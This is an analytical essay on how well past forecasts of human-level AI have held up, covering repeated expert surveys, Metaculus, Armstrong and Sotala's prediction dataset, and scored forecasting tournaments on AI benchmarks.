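Researchers can check a survey's forecast by repeating the survey to see whether the predicted date has changed, or by waiting for that date to pass. Neither is possible yet for the American public's median estimate that human-level AI was five years away, because the Sentience Institute has published no second median and the five years run until mid-2028. Most of the evidence comes from AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and much of it concerns smaller milestones.

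### Asking the same people twice

Most repeated surveys question new people each time, so a new result can reflect a change of mind or a change of respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) could separate the two by questioning some of the same people again. In autumn 2019, the team wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and asked them about HLMI again in the same words. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined forecast of those 49 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062 in the 2016 survey and by 2076 in the 2019 survey.

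The 14-year shift in a little over three years was not statistically significant. In a group of 49, a few people who raise their answers by a century can move the combined date by many years.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 289 researchers who had not taken part before. This group's date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, but the new researchers had read an easier definition, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. The easier definition should have led to an earlier date, so either researchers had become more pessimistic about AI progress or the change in definition made little difference.

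The same survey shows that researchers connect HLMI only loosely with the steps toward it. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 the date was 2034. Expecting that milestone 25 years sooner is some reason to expect HLMI sooner too, but the date for HLMI did not change.

In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. One point is a large difference on this scale, which puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average hardly moved,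 from 7.18 to 7.25.

The LEAP question fixed the year and asked about the size of the effect, so it can't show whether people would also give the same date if asked again. Nobody seems to have asked the same members of the public twice when human-level AI will arrive.

### How the experts' date has moved

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical in the first three editions of its expert survey, which makes the dates reasonably comparable. The estimated date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2060, 2047 and 2042 in later editions, and the estimated wait fell from 45 years to 37, 24 and 18.

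Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues imply 2060, because they describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a 37-year wait from the summer of 2022 ends in mid-2059.

The estimated date stayed about the same for six years, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two and a half. A change in the sample is unlikely to explain the jump in 2023. That year's survey invited researchers who had published at six venues instead of two, but those from the old and new venues gave similar answers. The obvious candidate for the cause is the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

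The latest sample has a different weakness. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey team thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where it found names. People at these companies know more about unreleased systems and also have a stake in the technology's success.

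A forecaster can move a date by 13 years without having made a mistake either time, if she has learned something in between. But she should not be able to see the change coming. Suppose she puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 30% and feels sure that she will say 50% next year. Then she already believes that the evidence supports 50%, and she should say so today. In symbols, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might give tomorrow:

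*P*(today) = E[*P*(tomorrow)].

The researchers' date has moved earlier in every new edition, though by only a year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, and later another five, each time within about 15 months. The researchers may have had two real surprises, or they may be slow to accept what they have seen, and four surveys are too few to tell. Either way, revisions this large matter to anyone who quotes 2042, because a sixth or seventh edition could easily give a date well outside the 2040s.

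Forecasters on Metaculus, who see how past predictions turned out, have also made large revisions. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander traces the site's predicted date for "weakly general" AI in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely affected it.

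Metaculus has been steadier since. In December 2023 its forecast date for a general AI system was August 2032, and in July 2026 it was October 2032, if both figures refer to the same question. The date moved by only two months, while the wait shrank from almost nine years to a little over six. A forecast should be this stable when nothing surprising happens, but a stable forecast can still be wrong.

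### Always the same distance away

People have long suspected that forecasters of human-level AI pick a comfortably distant date instead of estimating one. Alexander calls one version of this suspicion Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts tend to put powerful AI about thirty years ahead. That is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

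The HLMI forecasts don't fit well with the pattern of arrival dates staying the same number of years away, because the estimated wait fell from 45 years to 18. The survey's smaller milestones fit better. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay. The median shift was three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had kept the same dates and the six expected if they had kept the tasks the same number of years away.

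The fullest study of the habit is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, the 50% year when someone gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer when the entry was a survey, so a poll of dozens of people had the same weight as one journalist's guess.

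Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions differed widely, often by fifty years. The most common dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 by non-experts. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. They also tested a rumour that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

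The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", but not whether the predictor was an expert. "Expert authority" meant roughly that an expert had given a view without arguments, or that someone else had relied on experts. Sixty-two entries carried that label, the same number as the paper's "experts". The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several AI researchers therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given arguments. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and credited the open data for its discovery.

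Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than people outside all three fields. This is the opposite of the pattern in Walsh's survey and GovAI's, where lay people gave earlier dates than specialists. The table covers few predictions, though, all from people who chose to publish one and who may have been unusually keen or doubtful. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

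The paper also reports that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had been made about as far ahead as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failures were bound to come from the shorter predictions. Someone who said "in 20 years" in 1970 could be wrong by 2012, but someone who said "in 60 years" could not.

### Dates that have passed

Donald Michie's 1972 poll has had the most time for its predictions to be tested. Müller and Bostrom read five points from his graph of how long computer scientists thought it would take to reach adult human intelligence. Nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. These total 62%, so the graph leaves out over a third of the answers. The twenty-year date fell in 1992 and the fifty-year date in 2022. Nobody claims that computers had adult human intelligence in 1992,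 so at least one specialist in six predicted it far too early.

Other estimates were too late. In a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that a machine would pass an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, so systems of that year could very probably have passed the exam for nine-year-olds.

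The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, defining it more loosely as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The four groups surveyed gave 10% dates between 2020 and 2024, which have also passed. No such machine had arrived by 2022, but this is only weak evidence that 10% was too high, since that outcome had a 90% probability under a 10% forecast and 99% under a 1% forecast. It would take something like twenty unrelated events, each given a 10% chance and none happening, to make clear that 10% was too high.

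The passing of the date still carries some information. The experts' medians were 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. If we treat these as one person's forecast, that person should reason in 2022 that the first 10% is now ruled out and that 40 of the remaining 90 points lie before 2040:

(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44.

The chance of human-level AI by 2040 drops from 50% to 44%. If the chance then rises in a straight line to the respondents' 90% date of 2075, the new 50% date is about 2044. That four-year correction is small, and news about progress could easily outweigh it.

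In the Sentience Institute's survey, the public's median estimate was that AGI would arrive within two years, or by mid-2025. The institute had not defined AGI, so whether the estimate was right depends on what respondents meant by the term.

| What "AGI" might have meant in 2023 | What had happened | Verdict on "two years" |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that can talk about anything | Such chatbots were already on sale | Too late |
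| A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Researchers still disagreed in 2026 | Unsettled |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Nobody claims this | Too early |

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to its first customers in September 2026, shows why the middle row is hard to settle. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of such claims, disputed that Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month in *AGI has arrived*. If Brockman is right, the public's median was a little over a year too early, but if Marcus is right, we don't yet know how wrong it was. Brockman also has a commercial interest in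 calling Astra AGI, so his view can't settle the question.

A definition would narrow the dispute but not end it. The researchers in the Cybernews poll had all read the description in the middle row. Of these, 22.3% thought that such a system already existed, while Playtech reports that 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even specialists looking at the same systems can interpret terms such as "a wide range" and "well-trained" differently.

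LEAP's future vote and Metaculus's lists of tests both yield a result on a particular day, which the 2023 question never can.

### Forecasts of smaller milestones

Some narrower forecasts have clear results. In June 2023, Alexander and two other judges graded the researchers' forecasts for the 32 tasks. By his count, the 2016 researchers had dated six tasks too early and six too late, and only one task fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

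The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse with the same list. AI did nine tasks earlier than they had forecast and none later, and they had given eight of those nine a less than 10% chance of being done so early.

| Task | Year achieved, by Alexander's grading | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
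| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The date that researchers gave for the poker milestone in 2022 was eight years after a machine had already reached it. Some may have assumed that the survey asked only about things that hadn't happened yet. But that can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they put between four and ten years away and which ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey closed.

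Alexander argues that both groups predicted AI milestones about the same number of years ahead, and that these predictions happened to be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to trust a group just because its last forecasts came true. His verdict on the 2016 group also depends on when he graded its forecasts. The group expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051. Two years after he wrote, AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, which suggests that 2051 was about 25 years too late.

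Forecasters in other contests have also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted progress on two AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They guessed too low, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023; AI specialists guessed lower still.

The largest such test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had results. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the level AI actually reached.

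| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. In Steinhardt's contests the specialists did worse, so neither group has been consistently more accurate.

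The experts' advantage may also have come from optimism rather than knowledge. In the same tournament, specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. These specialists were different people from the AI experts, but both groups expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast.

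These results weaken any argument that the public must be wrong because experts give later dates. In 2023 experts put HLMI 24 years away, but experts of the same period underestimated progress on many of the tests we can score. Their HLMI date may be too late for the same reason, though the benchmark errors don't tell us by how much. A system can do very well on exam questions long before it can run a hospital ward, so a forecaster who underestimates progress on exams may still overestimate progress on hospital work.

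### The public, experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The tournament also tested an educated sample of the public. Their typical accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant's, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of that group. There was little difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters.

This is the best direct evidence on how well the public forecasts, and it is unfavourable. But the score covers all 38 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture, so the public may have done better or worse on AI alone. The score also compares individual forecasters, while a poll reports a median. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved their accuracy by about one standard deviation. If the public gained as much, their median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations below a typical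 participant.

Individually, even the better forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. Their combined forecasts were slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but no more accurate than the trend rule. The trend rule can't be applied to human-level AI, because there is no agreed measure whose trend could be continued.

One LEAP question about AI itself allows a comparison of all three groups. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for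 an Anthropic model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines whether people who expect HLMI early make better short-term forecasts. It scores predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. They were not typical of the public, since 73% said they had some experience in AI and half expected HLMI by 2030.

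| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
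| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were more accurate than the tournament's, partly because they covered only a year. Some also look bolder than they were because of the starting figures. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's model o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers updated the figures they showed to later respondents. The revenue forecast was much too low, although most respondents were AI enthusiasts.

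Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Epoch AI, this isn't surprising, because two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about how much the scores matter for human-level AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament's next batch comes due in 2030 and will be a harder test because those forecasts look further ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
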